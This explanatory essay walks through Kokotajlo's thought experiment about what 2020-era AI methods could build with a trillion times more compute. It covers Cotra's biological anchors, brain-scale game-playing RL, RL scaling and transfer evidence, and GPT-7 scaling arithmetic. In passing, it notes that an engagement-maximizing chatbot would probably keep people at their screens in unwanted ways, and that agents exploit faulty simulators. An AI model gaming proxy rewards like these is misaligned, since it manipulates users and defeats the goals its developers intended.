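# Five research programs that might reach transformative AI with a trillion times more compute

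## The question of what a trillion times more compute could build

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition concerns only the AI's effects, not whether it is one program or many or whether it resembles a human mind. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, quantified the change as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a lay summary of her work, defines TAI more loosely as AI that leads to a "qualitatively different future" and focuses on systems that could automate the human work behind science and technology.

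Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it will. Some forecasts start from computing power, partly because it is easy to measure and partly because past AI systems improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a well-known thought experiment of this kind, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), for a larger investigation that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had commissioned. He asked what developers could build with the AI methods of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and sketched five research programs.

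### The size of the budget

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure its speed. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's outputs. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the adjustments come from trial and error. The system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

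An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" means a factor of 10^12, or a trillion. The baseline is the training compute of two existing systems. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained with RL to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text, took about 3×10^23. A trillion times AlphaStar's compute is about 10^35 FLOP.

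A machine that performed 1.7×10^18 FLOP every second, without pause or waste, would complete GPT-3's training in about two days but would need more than 1.8 billion years to perform 10^35 FLOP. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) put the cost of training AlphaStar at around $1 million. At the same price per operation, 10^35 FLOP would cost $10^18, which is thousands of times the world's annual economic output. Kokotajlo took the 10^35 figure from Cotra's forecast.

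### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra divided the question of when TAI will arrive into two: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and in what year somebody could afford that much.

The first question is much harder, and Cotra answered it with a probability distribution. She used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. That question has several defensible readings. One can count the computation a single brain does while it grows up, the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, or the computation needed to train an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. Each reading gives an "anchor". The weight on an anchor is Cotra's probability that it correctly describes the minimum compute required.

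| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's processing from birth to age 32, adjusted upward because artificial learning is less efficient | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of about brain power that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
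| Medium horizon | A network of about brain power that gets useful feedback after hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network of about brain power that gets useful feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The processing of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The three "horizon" anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and they share one formula:

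Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is how much processing the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed for one useful training signal. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training signals a network of that size needs, which Cotra extrapolated from existing networks with α near 0.8. She centered F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on 3×10^14. For the medium anchor, H centers on about nine hours, or 3×10^4 seconds. The reported median implies about 10^14 training signals, since 10^16 × 3×10^4 × 10^14 = 3×10^34. The three anchors differ only in H, which moves the median from 10^31 to 10^38. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty about these anchors.

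The table also shows where 10^35 comes from. Starting with the anchor that has the lowest compute requirement, the cumulative weights are 5%, then 25%, then 35% with the genome anchor. The medium anchor raises the total from 35% to 65%, so the 50% point falls near that anchor's median of 3×10^34. This is a rough count because the anchors are wide, overlapping distributions, but Kokotajlo also reads the median of the combined distribution as roughly 10^35. On Cotra's view, there was therefore about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

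Cotra told Filan that assigning those weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. She set them partly from the top down. She thought it about 90% likely that the compute of evolution or less would suffice, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would. She then judged the anchors requiring less compute one at a time, leaving 15% for the long-horizon anchor. She thought a 25% chance that every anchor is too low was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. As a check, she gave all the anchors equal weight. The median hardly moved, though the probability of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

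Cotra also adjusted her estimates on economic grounds. If AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP were enough for TAI, some company would presumably have built it already, so she set the probability below that level to about zero and discounted the range from 10^23 to 10^27 by progressively smaller amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The remaining distribution still spanned some 22 orders of magnitude, which the median alone doesn't show.

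For the second question, affordability, Cotra extrapolated three trends. Epoch AI, a research organization that wrote a visual guide to the report, summarizes them:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after a total fall of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
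- Better algorithms double the efficiency of training every two to three years, up to a cap that varies with the anchor.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, and TAI becomes affordable once effective compute reaches the requirement. These inputs gave a median year of 2052, with about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030 and about a 78% chance before 2100. The median now looks late to many forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to the third trend. In 2021, Kokotajlo disagreed with the distribution over requirements because he thought Cotra had placed far too much probability above 10^35.

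### The hypothetical

Suppose that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer on Earth, including graduate students' laptops, 10^12 times faster. Memory, bandwidth and other computing resources grow by the same factor. Kokotajlo added this stipulation in an edit, and it matters because a faster processor is no help if it has to wait for data. Over the next five years, the deep-learning boom proceeds as it did in reality, but with a trillion times more compute. DeepMind uses 10^35 FLOP where it actually used 10^23 on AlphaStar. The many smaller projects in universities and companies use 10^32 FLOP instead of about 10^20, so an ordinary experiment takes several hundred million times GPT-3's training compute.

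The five years give researchers time to learn to use such machines while general knowledge about AI stays near its 2020 level. This roughly matches Cotra's assumption of two to five years of effort when she asked what 2020's methods could do. Kokotajlo told readers to ignore side effects that would spoil the exercise. For instance, so much computing power might make people more cautious about AI, or they might never have bothered to develop modern methods for splitting work across many processors.

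The fairy in Kokotajlo's thought experiment multiplies only computing hardware. It provides no extra text or better brain scanners, and chemistry experiments take as long as before. Simulation can replace some of this, but only where people know how to write the simulation. Kokotajlo concedes that scanners in 2020 were not good enough to reconstruct any particular person's brain.

His five programs, with the plain names that will serve from here on and his own names in brackets, are these:

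- Brain-scale game-playing (OmegaStar). Developers enlarge AlphaStar by about seven orders of magnitude, to the size of a human brain, and train it on thousands of different games as well as on text, images and video.
- The amplified language model (Amp(GPT-7)). Developers train a language model with almost a million times the parameters of GPT-3, run it inside large programs that call it again and again, and breed the programs that perform best.
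- Simulated evolution (Crystal Nights, after a short story). Artificial creatures compete and reproduce in a virtual world whose designers have arranged it to favor intelligence.
- Simulated engineering (Skunkworks). Computers generate designs for rocket engines, antennas or molecular machines, test them in very detailed simulations, and improve the best over many generations.
- The rough brain copy (Neuromorph). Researchers scan a brain, build a simulation that resembles the scan, fill the gaps with random but biologically plausible detail, and keep adjusting it until it does something intelligent.

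"GPT-7" was a made-up name for a hypothetical system, unrelated to any later product. Kokotajlo credited the last two ideas to Connor Leahy, who had commented on drafts. Kokotajlo also said he was not an AI scientist and asked readers to picture each program as experts would build it after practicing on smaller versions.

### Question Two

In Question One, Kokotajlo asked what projects could build with a trillion times more compute. In Question Two, he asked how likely TAI would be to appear in this world by the end of 2020. He meant the second question as a concrete way of asking for a number in Cotra's model, the probability that a transformative model would take 10^35 FLOP or less with the methods of 2020. Cotra's distribution gives about 50%.

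The two are similar but not identical. Cotra's distribution covers the compute needed to train one model, but in Kokotajlo's world simulated engineering could change history without anyone training a transformative model. His world also contains many groups that can each use enormous amounts of compute, and a lucky success by any of them counts. Someone could therefore fully accept Cotra's distribution and still answer Question Two with a probability somewhat above 50%.

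Kokotajlo's first answer was 90%, which he later lowered. All five programs seemed to him likely to produce something transformative within five years, perhaps immediately, and only one has to work. He also expected that there were other programs he had not thought of. His "inside view", the estimate from his own understanding before allowing for disagreement or unknown problems, was 99%, but he lowered it because he recognized that it was overconfident. The only way he could describe the programs failing was that intelligence might need a very special mental structure that only a blind search larger than the simulated evolution could find. He asked people with lower estimates to tell him what they had in mind.

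This is a thin argument, and Kokotajlo called it an intuition pump. Being unable to think of how an untried project will fail is only weak evidence that it will work, since engineers are often surprised by details that nobody could have listed beforehand. The 90% is best read as one careful reader's impression of the scenario after studying Cotra's work. It helped locate the disagreement, because Kokotajlo had gone through her model and found that many of his objections barely changed the date of TAI, while this one changed it a lot.

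### Turning the question around

Forecasters usually imagine an AI technology and ask how much compute it would need. Kokotajlo instead fixed the amount of compute and asked what people could do with it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist considered this reversal an important contribution in an otherwise rather critical review. The usual approach tacitly assumes that the imagined technology would be a sensible use of the resources, but there might be an easier way to get the same result, or a better one, with the same resources. Such alternatives are much easier to notice when the amount of compute is fixed and one has to decide how to use it.

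For example, anyone with the 10^41 FLOP that the evolution anchor allots to rerunning natural selection could instead train an ordinary neural network with a million times Kokotajlo's already enormous budget, and would surely try that first. Cotra's method partly allows for this, since her weights refer to the minimum compute required, so a route that needs more compute is irrelevant if one that needs less works. But her list of routes came from biology. Starting from the budget brings in candidates that correspond to no anchor, such as the programs built around a language model. Another reviewer saw the same advantage in this approach, which lets a forecaster use what is known about particular kinds of AI system, including how their performance has changed with scale, without relying entirely on one of them.

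The five programs themselves impressed nostalgebraist much less. He complained that Kokotajlo describes their inputs but leaves the reader to fill in the results. For example, Kokotajlo says how many generations of search the compute budget would allow, but not what abilities to expect from them or why a tenth as many would fall short. Everyone already knows that 10^35 is a large number, but the size of the inputs cannot show whether the output would be transformative.

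This seems right, and Kokotajlo mostly accepted it. He replied that he could have argued from scaling laws (fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or compute grow) and from AlphaStar's success at its one game. He left this out because he lacked time and space and was uneasy about publishing a persuasive design for very powerful AI. The same worry influenced the size of the compute budget. He thought he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, though not with three, and chose twelve to keep his sketches further from anything a reader might soon be able to build.

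## Game-playing reinforcement learning at the size of a brain

This research program would make AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, about ten million times larger, bringing it to the size of a brain. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that each can only partly see. A match takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. At each step AlphaStar had roughly 10^26 possible actions to choose from, and it received a win or loss signal only at the end of the match.

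### How AlphaStar learned to play

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a system that first learned to copy people and then practiced against versions of itself. It learned to copy from 971,000 recorded matches by players from the top 22%. At every step the network predicted the player's next action, and training adjusted its parameters to make the player's actual choice more likely. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players.

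DeepMind then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that trains only against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind therefore trained a league of twelve agents at the same time. Three were "main agents", one for each of the game's playable races. The other nine searched for weaknesses, some in the main agents and some in the league as a whole. At intervals, DeepMind froze copies of the agents and added them to the pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players. The main agents played most often against the opponents they struggled to beat. Under the default rule, an agent with probability x of beating an opponent played that opponent with a frequency proportional to (1 − x)^p, so it stopped playing opponents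 that it always beat.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers, with a cap on how fast it could act, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players with each race. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than every human, and its opponents had no chance to study its habits over repeated matches.

One of the paper's smaller experiments, which removed the human data, matters for anyone who wants to enlarge the system. Results are given as Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected win rate, and zero is set here at a player that never acts. The full method reached 1,540. The same amount of reinforcement learning without any human data reached 149, far below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. This is because random trial and error almost never finds the thousands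 of correct steps needed to build, say, an air force and use it well, so the agent never discovers that air forces are worth having.

The other experiment was about forgetting. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the full method, but it won only 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the full method. It had kept improving against current opponents while losing the ability to beat some old ones.

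AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, and training took about 10^23 FLOP. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days, using each step twice. AlphaStar made a decision roughly every 370 milliseconds, so each agent trained on about a thousand years of StarCraft.

### From AlphaStar to OmegaStar

Multiplying AlphaStar's parameters by 10^7 gives about 1.4×10^15, at or slightly above the upper estimate for synapses in a human brain. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo remarks that the original has only about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. A network ten million times larger needs about ten million times more arithmetic per step, so the same amount of play costs

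10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP.

Kokotajlo treats this as an upper limit for reaching AlphaStar's level at StarCraft, since larger models tend to need less data to reach a given performance. He then trains the network for as long on every game in the library of Steam, an online store that listed about 30,000 of them:

30,000 × 10^30 = 3×10^34 FLOP.

The post gives the total as 10^34 FLOP, "a mere 10%" of the budget, but the correct share is 30%. The design still fits the budget, with 7×10^34 FLOP left over.

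If the network learned the games one after another, it would probably overwrite what it had learned from the early ones, as neural networks usually do when their training data changes. The developers could avoid this by interleaving the games. OmegaStar would play one for a short while, move on to the next, and return to the first much later, so no single game would dominate the updates for long.

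OmegaStar uses the remaining compute for prediction tasks, which Kokotajlo presents as further games. It reads the whole internet and predicts the next word, fills in covered words and parts of pictures, and predicts how videos continue. He cites an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that a brain-sized language model would need only about 10^30 FLOP to predict text as well as a human. Finally, OmegaStar talks with billions of people online as a chatbot and is scored on user engagement.

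Cotra's formula gives a way to check whether this is enough training. Suppose the only useful signal is the result of a ten-minute match, so that the horizon length H is 600 seconds. Cotra's central value is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and she expects a brain-sized network to need roughly 10^14 signals. The requirement is then 10^16 × 600 × 10^14, or 6×10^32 FLOP. OmegaStar's game training alone uses fifty times that much, so by Cotra's estimate it has enough compute to learn ten-minute games. It is unclear whether such training would teach a system to do work whose success can only be judged after months, for which her long-horizon anchor requires 10^38 FLOP.

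OmegaStar also needs several things that extra compute would not provide. The result without human data suggests that many complex games would need recordings of good play that include the players' actions, not just video, and few of the 30,000 games have an archive comparable to StarCraft's. AlphaStar received a purpose-built, structured list of visible units and their properties, whereas OmegaStar would have to work from the screen or from 30,000 custom interfaces. Someone would also have to define success in each game, which is trivial in StarCraft but awkward in a city-building game that people play for pleasure. Many games have no opponent, so self-play could not keep providing rivals of about the right strength.

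These problems look surmountable. Experts with five years and a trillion times more compute could write a common interface for the games, and a network trained on an enormous amount of video might already have learned roughly what players do. But because of these problems, giving the network as much time on each game as AlphaStar had wouldn't guarantee AlphaStar's level of play on each one.

Kokotajlo hopes that OmegaStar would do more than master 30,000 separate games. With such a large brain and such varied experience, it might pick up general skills such as exploring, planning and working out what an opponent wants, instead of learning a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each game. AlphaStar offers no evidence for this. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race, and when the game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the final test, the team had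 AlphaStar play only on the four maps it already knew. For this approach to succeed, performance has to keep rising with scale, practice on many games has to help with games the system has never seen, and skill at games has to carry over to work that people care about.

### Whether performance rises predictably with scale

When Kokotajlo wrote, scaling laws for language models were well known, but reinforcement learning had few comparable results. One difficulty is that an agent produces its own training data, so the data change as it improves. Another is that game scores are hard to extrapolate, because they can stay flat through long stretches of training and then jump when the agent reaches a richer part of the game.

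*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) dealt with the second problem by replacing an agent's score with its "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good agent. Across a range of environments, intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. A power law means that each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The best model size also followed a power law in the compute budget. But because intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, it does not predict how well the next agent will actually play.

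Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since made and checked that kind of forecast in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained agents on Starpilot, a simple shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with several dungeon floors. Both games generate new levels each time. They treated every pair of agents as opponents, compared their scores on the same 1,024 levels, and converted the results into Elo ratings. They then fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of compute for runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, and compared its predictions with larger runs.

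The line rose by about 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute on roughly four levels out of five. At 10^18 FLOP, the predictions missed the actual win rates by about 6 percentage points. At 10^19, a hundred times beyond the fitted data, they were about 80 Elo points too high in both games, which corresponds to 11 percentage points in win rate. The line fitted to ordinary game scores predicted far less accurately, especially in Craftax. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play and the earlier agent used 4 billion.

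This is good evidence that even a simple algorithm benefits steadily from scale, but it is limited support for OmegaStar. Zheng and colleagues verified their forecasts over two orders of magnitude, and Kokotajlo's budget is sixteen orders of magnitude larger than their largest run. Both final errors were also in the optimistic direction. Elo only ranks agents against one another, so a steady rise in Elo would not show when an agent had learned to do anything new.

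Their Craftax results also include an exception. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost at 3×10^14, and won again at 10^15. The researchers think the game's design is the cause. Its first level has enemies that are fairly easy to kill and an open door to a dungeon that is hard to find but leads to more reward. Agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting when they learned to reach the dungeon. Because they were replacing one skill with another, the larger network's extra capacity didn't help, while the smaller network could train on more play with the same compute. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law probably doesn't hold for every environment. A collection of 30,000 games would contain many such quirks, and interleaving the games doesn't help when one skill displaces another within the same game.

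The experiments also bear on OmegaStar's proportions. In both games the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44. Under the fitted laws, seven extra orders of magnitude of compute would therefore be split into about three for a larger network and four for more play, but Kokotajlo puts all seven into the network for any one game. His design looks better when the games are counted together, because 30,000 of them add four and a half orders of magnitude of experience. That makes seven for size and four and a half for experience, whereas the laws imply about five and six and a half. The mismatch is tolerable for such a rough sketch, but the games can be counted together only if experience in one helps in the others. Otherwise the network is far too large for the amount it plays each game.

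Other work suggests that the choice of algorithm matters as much as the amount of compute. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali et al., 2025) used networks of up to 1,024 layers in a field where two to five had been usual. Its simulated robots were rewarded only for reaching specified goals, and the extra depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) found that larger versions of its DreamerV3 algorithm both scored higher and needed less play, as Kokotajlo assumed. DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions, then practices inside those predictions. With one set of settings, it handled more than 150 tasks and collected diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human recordings. Collecting diamonds takes a long sequence of steps, of the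 kind that AlphaStar could not find by unaided exploration.

So the dependence on human data may be less severe than AlphaStar's result suggests. However, DreamerV3 trains a new network for each task, so it reuses only the learning method, which people designed. OmegaStar needs to carry learned skills from one task to the next.

### Whether practice on many games helps with new ones

DeepMind tested this directly a few months after Kokotajlo's post. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional playground in which software generates the landscape and rules of each game. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Without further practice, they then made reasonable attempts at nearly all the games held back from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. On some harder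 new games, half an hour of additional training was enough for them, while agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

A successor, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023), came even closer to what OmegaStar would need. It gave an agent several attempts at the same unfamiliar problem and a memory of the earlier ones. The agent's parameters stayed fixed, yet it improved from attempt to attempt about as quickly as human players did. It had learned how to experiment and use the results by training on a huge variety of problems. This ability grew with network size, memory length and the variety of training problems, all of which OmegaStar would have in abundance.

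These are the best results in OmegaStar's favor, but they cover only a narrow range of unseen games. XLand's games all share the same physics, the same body and a small set of goals, such as holding an object or standing near another player. An agent that has learned to move, look around and push blocks has already learned much of what the next game requires. Steam's library is far more varied. A puzzle about arranging symbols, for example, has little in common with a racing game.

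Gato, another DeepMind system, covered a wider range of tasks with a different method, imitating recordings of specialist agents. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna et al., 2022) reports that a single network of 1.2 billion parameters learned 604 tasks this way, including playing video games, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It passed half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. This showed that one network can hold hundreds of unrelated skills. The evidence for transfer to new tasks was mixed. Earlier training reduced the number of examples Gato needed on some of them, but on the Atari game Boxing, which looks quite unlike its training data, a network trained from scratch did better.

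Learning therefore transfers between similar games, but less so as the games become more different. Optimistically, if the training collection is large and varied enough, any new game will resemble something in it. Kokotajlo's 30,000 games would test this much more severely than XLand did. But no one has measured how performance on truly different games changes with the variety of training games, and the experiments so far cannot show whether 30,000 would be plenty or far too few.

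### From games to real work

AlphaStar's creators hoped from the beginning that their methods would matter outside games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots also have to make quick decisions with incomplete information and a vast choice of actions. This similarity is a reason to think the training method might work on such problems, but a much weaker reason to think that an agent trained on games would be good at them. Surgeons and goalkeepers both make quick decisions with incomplete information, but being good at one job doesn't make someone good at the other.

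DeepMind's later work in this direction no longer started from games alone. SIMA 2, which the company presented in November 2025, is built on Gemini, DeepMind's general language model, which the researchers trained further on game play. It plays commercial three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It follows spoken or written instructions and can make progress in games it did not train on. According to DeepMind, the agent's weaknesses include a short memory and difficulty with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

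The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has produced a similar pattern on a larger scale. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed it to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar interactive games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score of any leading AI model at the March launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

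That last figure comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and its chosen actions back to the game. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model retains from a long session. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, because the standard harness keeps the surrounding software constant. Given the gap between the two scores, much of what still looked like poor play seems to have been trouble keeping track of a long history.

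All of these systems grew out of language models. Their developers also train them with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems in mathematics, programming and computer use, but the systems get most of their knowledge of the world from text and images. They have become good at unfamiliar games without training on anything like OmegaStar's 30,000. This weakens one motive for the program, the belief that general skill at acting in new situations would have to come from acting in a great many situations of the same kind. Human writing contains a lot of advice about exploring, forming hypotheses and avoiding mistakes, and apparently a model can use some of it in a game that nobody has described.

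ARC-AGI-3 isn't a fair comparison of language models and game-playing agents, because developers have used far more compute on language models than on any descendant of AlphaStar. A network that had played games for millions of years might do at least as well, so the results don't show that brain-scale game-playing would have failed. The language models' success also supports OmegaStar in a sense, since its training includes predicting all the text on the internet. But Kokotajlo added the text to use up leftover compute, and it might contribute more to OmegaStar's usefulness than the games do.

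Even if OmegaStar became superhuman at all games, as Kokotajlo expected from AlphaStar's success at one, that alone would not change the world economy. Somebody would also have to turn valuable work into a game, or the skills would have to transfer by themselves. There is almost no evidence that skills transfer spontaneously from games to work such as running a laboratory, mainly because no one has built a game-trained agent large enough to make testing this worthwhile.

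### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, one of AlphaStar's senior authors, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a broader argument for this kind of program that does not depend on video games. They argue that systems that learn from human data can absorb what people already know but have difficulty going beyond it. In fields such as mathematics and programming, developers have already used much of the best human material. A system that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them produces its own new data, which become more demanding as the system improves.

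Silver and Sutton's examples include AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated some hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks whether each step is valid. For fields where answers can't be formally checked, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Feedback from users would adjust which measurements count. Such agents would learn continually over months or years instead of in isolated conversations.

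AlphaStar surpassed 84% of players by imitating people, and it needed practice to surpass 99.8%. But practice without imitation left it weaker than a computer opponent meant for beginners. Practice helped most when the system already had a great deal of human knowledge. AlphaProof also had such knowledge, from a hundred thousand human proofs.

The main objection is that games and formal proofs suit this method unusually well. A StarCraft match gives an exact result after ten minutes and costs almost nothing to run, so each AlphaStar agent could learn from tens of millions of matches. When managing a company, negotiating a treaty or testing a drug, results come late, depend on many other things and cost a great deal to obtain. Cheap measurements tend to be poor substitutes for what people want, as Kokotajlo's own example of a chatbot that maximizes user engagement shows. A system with OmegaStar's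 abilities would probably keep people at their screens in ways that no one would want.

Simulation is the natural answer, and a trillion times more compute helps with it. Running the game took a noticeable share of AlphaStar's compute, since the league ran 16,000 simultaneous matches for each of its twelve agents, on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 processor cores. For OmegaStar that share would hardly matter, because the network needs ten million times more compute per step while the game needs the same amount as before. But existing games are available only because someone has already written them. A simulator of a hospital or a research group would have to reproduce how patients or colleagues respond, and nobody knows how to specify that. Faster computers do not solve this problem, and an agent trained in a faulty simulator will learn to exploit its faults.

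The alternative is to learn directly from the world, as Silver and Sutton recommend. This avoids faulty simulators but is slower, because a trillion times more compute doesn't speed up real events. Many copies of an agent can collect experience in parallel, and billions of chatbot users would provide a lot of it, but a two-year project still takes two years to yield its first result. Game-playing reinforcement learning at the size of a brain is therefore a strong candidate for work with fast and reliable feedback. That includes much of programming and mathematics, and perhaps enough of AI research to make the approach transformative. For slower work, it has to rely on skills that transfer from other tasks or on what it learned from reading.

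## A language model a million times larger than GPT-3

Kokotajlo's second program starts with training a language model, whereas OmegaStar is trained on internet data only to use up spare compute. Developers would train "GPT-7", a language model with 10^17 parameters, on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video, about 570,000 times GPT-3's parameters and 330,000 times its data. This training alone would take more than half of the 10^35 FLOP.

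### What training does and what it costs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answers.

A language model's error is usually measured by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach a loss of zero, because writing is never completely predictable.

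Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the adjustments takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, training therefore costs about

C = 6 × N × D.

Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives the training compute. For GPT-3, with 1.75×10^11 parameters and 3×10^11 tokens, this is 3×10^23 FLOP. For GPT-7, with 10^17 parameters and 10^17 tokens, it is 6×10^34 FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives 10^34 FLOP for GPT-7 because it omits the factor of six, which Kokotajlo uses elsewhere in the same passage. With the factor included, training the model would use 60% of the budget.

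### How to divide compute between size and data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under its compute law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%. GPT-7 would use nearly 2×10^11 times GPT-3's compute, so its loss would be about 27% of GPT-3's. Kokotajlo's figure is 25%. He noted that GPT-3 had roughly half the loss of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, and asked readers to imagine an improvement twice as large.

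Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data and stop well before the models finish improving.

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) describes a conflict, first noticed by Kaplan's team, between the compute law and their law for limited data. A model has to process each token at least once, so the data law implies that reaching any given loss takes at least 6ND of compute. Beyond about 10^12 parameters, that minimum is more than the compute law says should be enough. Finnveden expected the data law to hold and the compute law to fail, so that large models would need more compute than the compute law implied.

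Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then reexamined the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, and by more than 7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. It also beat GPT-3, which has two and a half times as many parameters.

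Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. GPT-3 and Gopher had used only one or two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error in the 2020 advice to evidence from the early part of training runs instead of complete runs. This made large models with short training look better than they were.

Hoffmann's team summarized their results in a formula:

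L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. For a fixed compute budget, increasing N means decreasing D, and the best split is the one where shifting compute in either direction would not lower the loss. If α and β are equal, the best split is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result. With α near 0.35, a D/N of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

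At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-7's compute budget would train a model with about 2.2×10^16 parameters on 4.5×10^17 tokens (6 × N × 20N = 6×10^34). This is a smaller model with more data than Kokotajlo proposed. But the ratio of 20 is uncertain this far from the evidence. Hoffmann's published fit has exponents of α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for data, and over eleven orders of magnitude of compute, this small difference would make the best ratio about twelve times larger.

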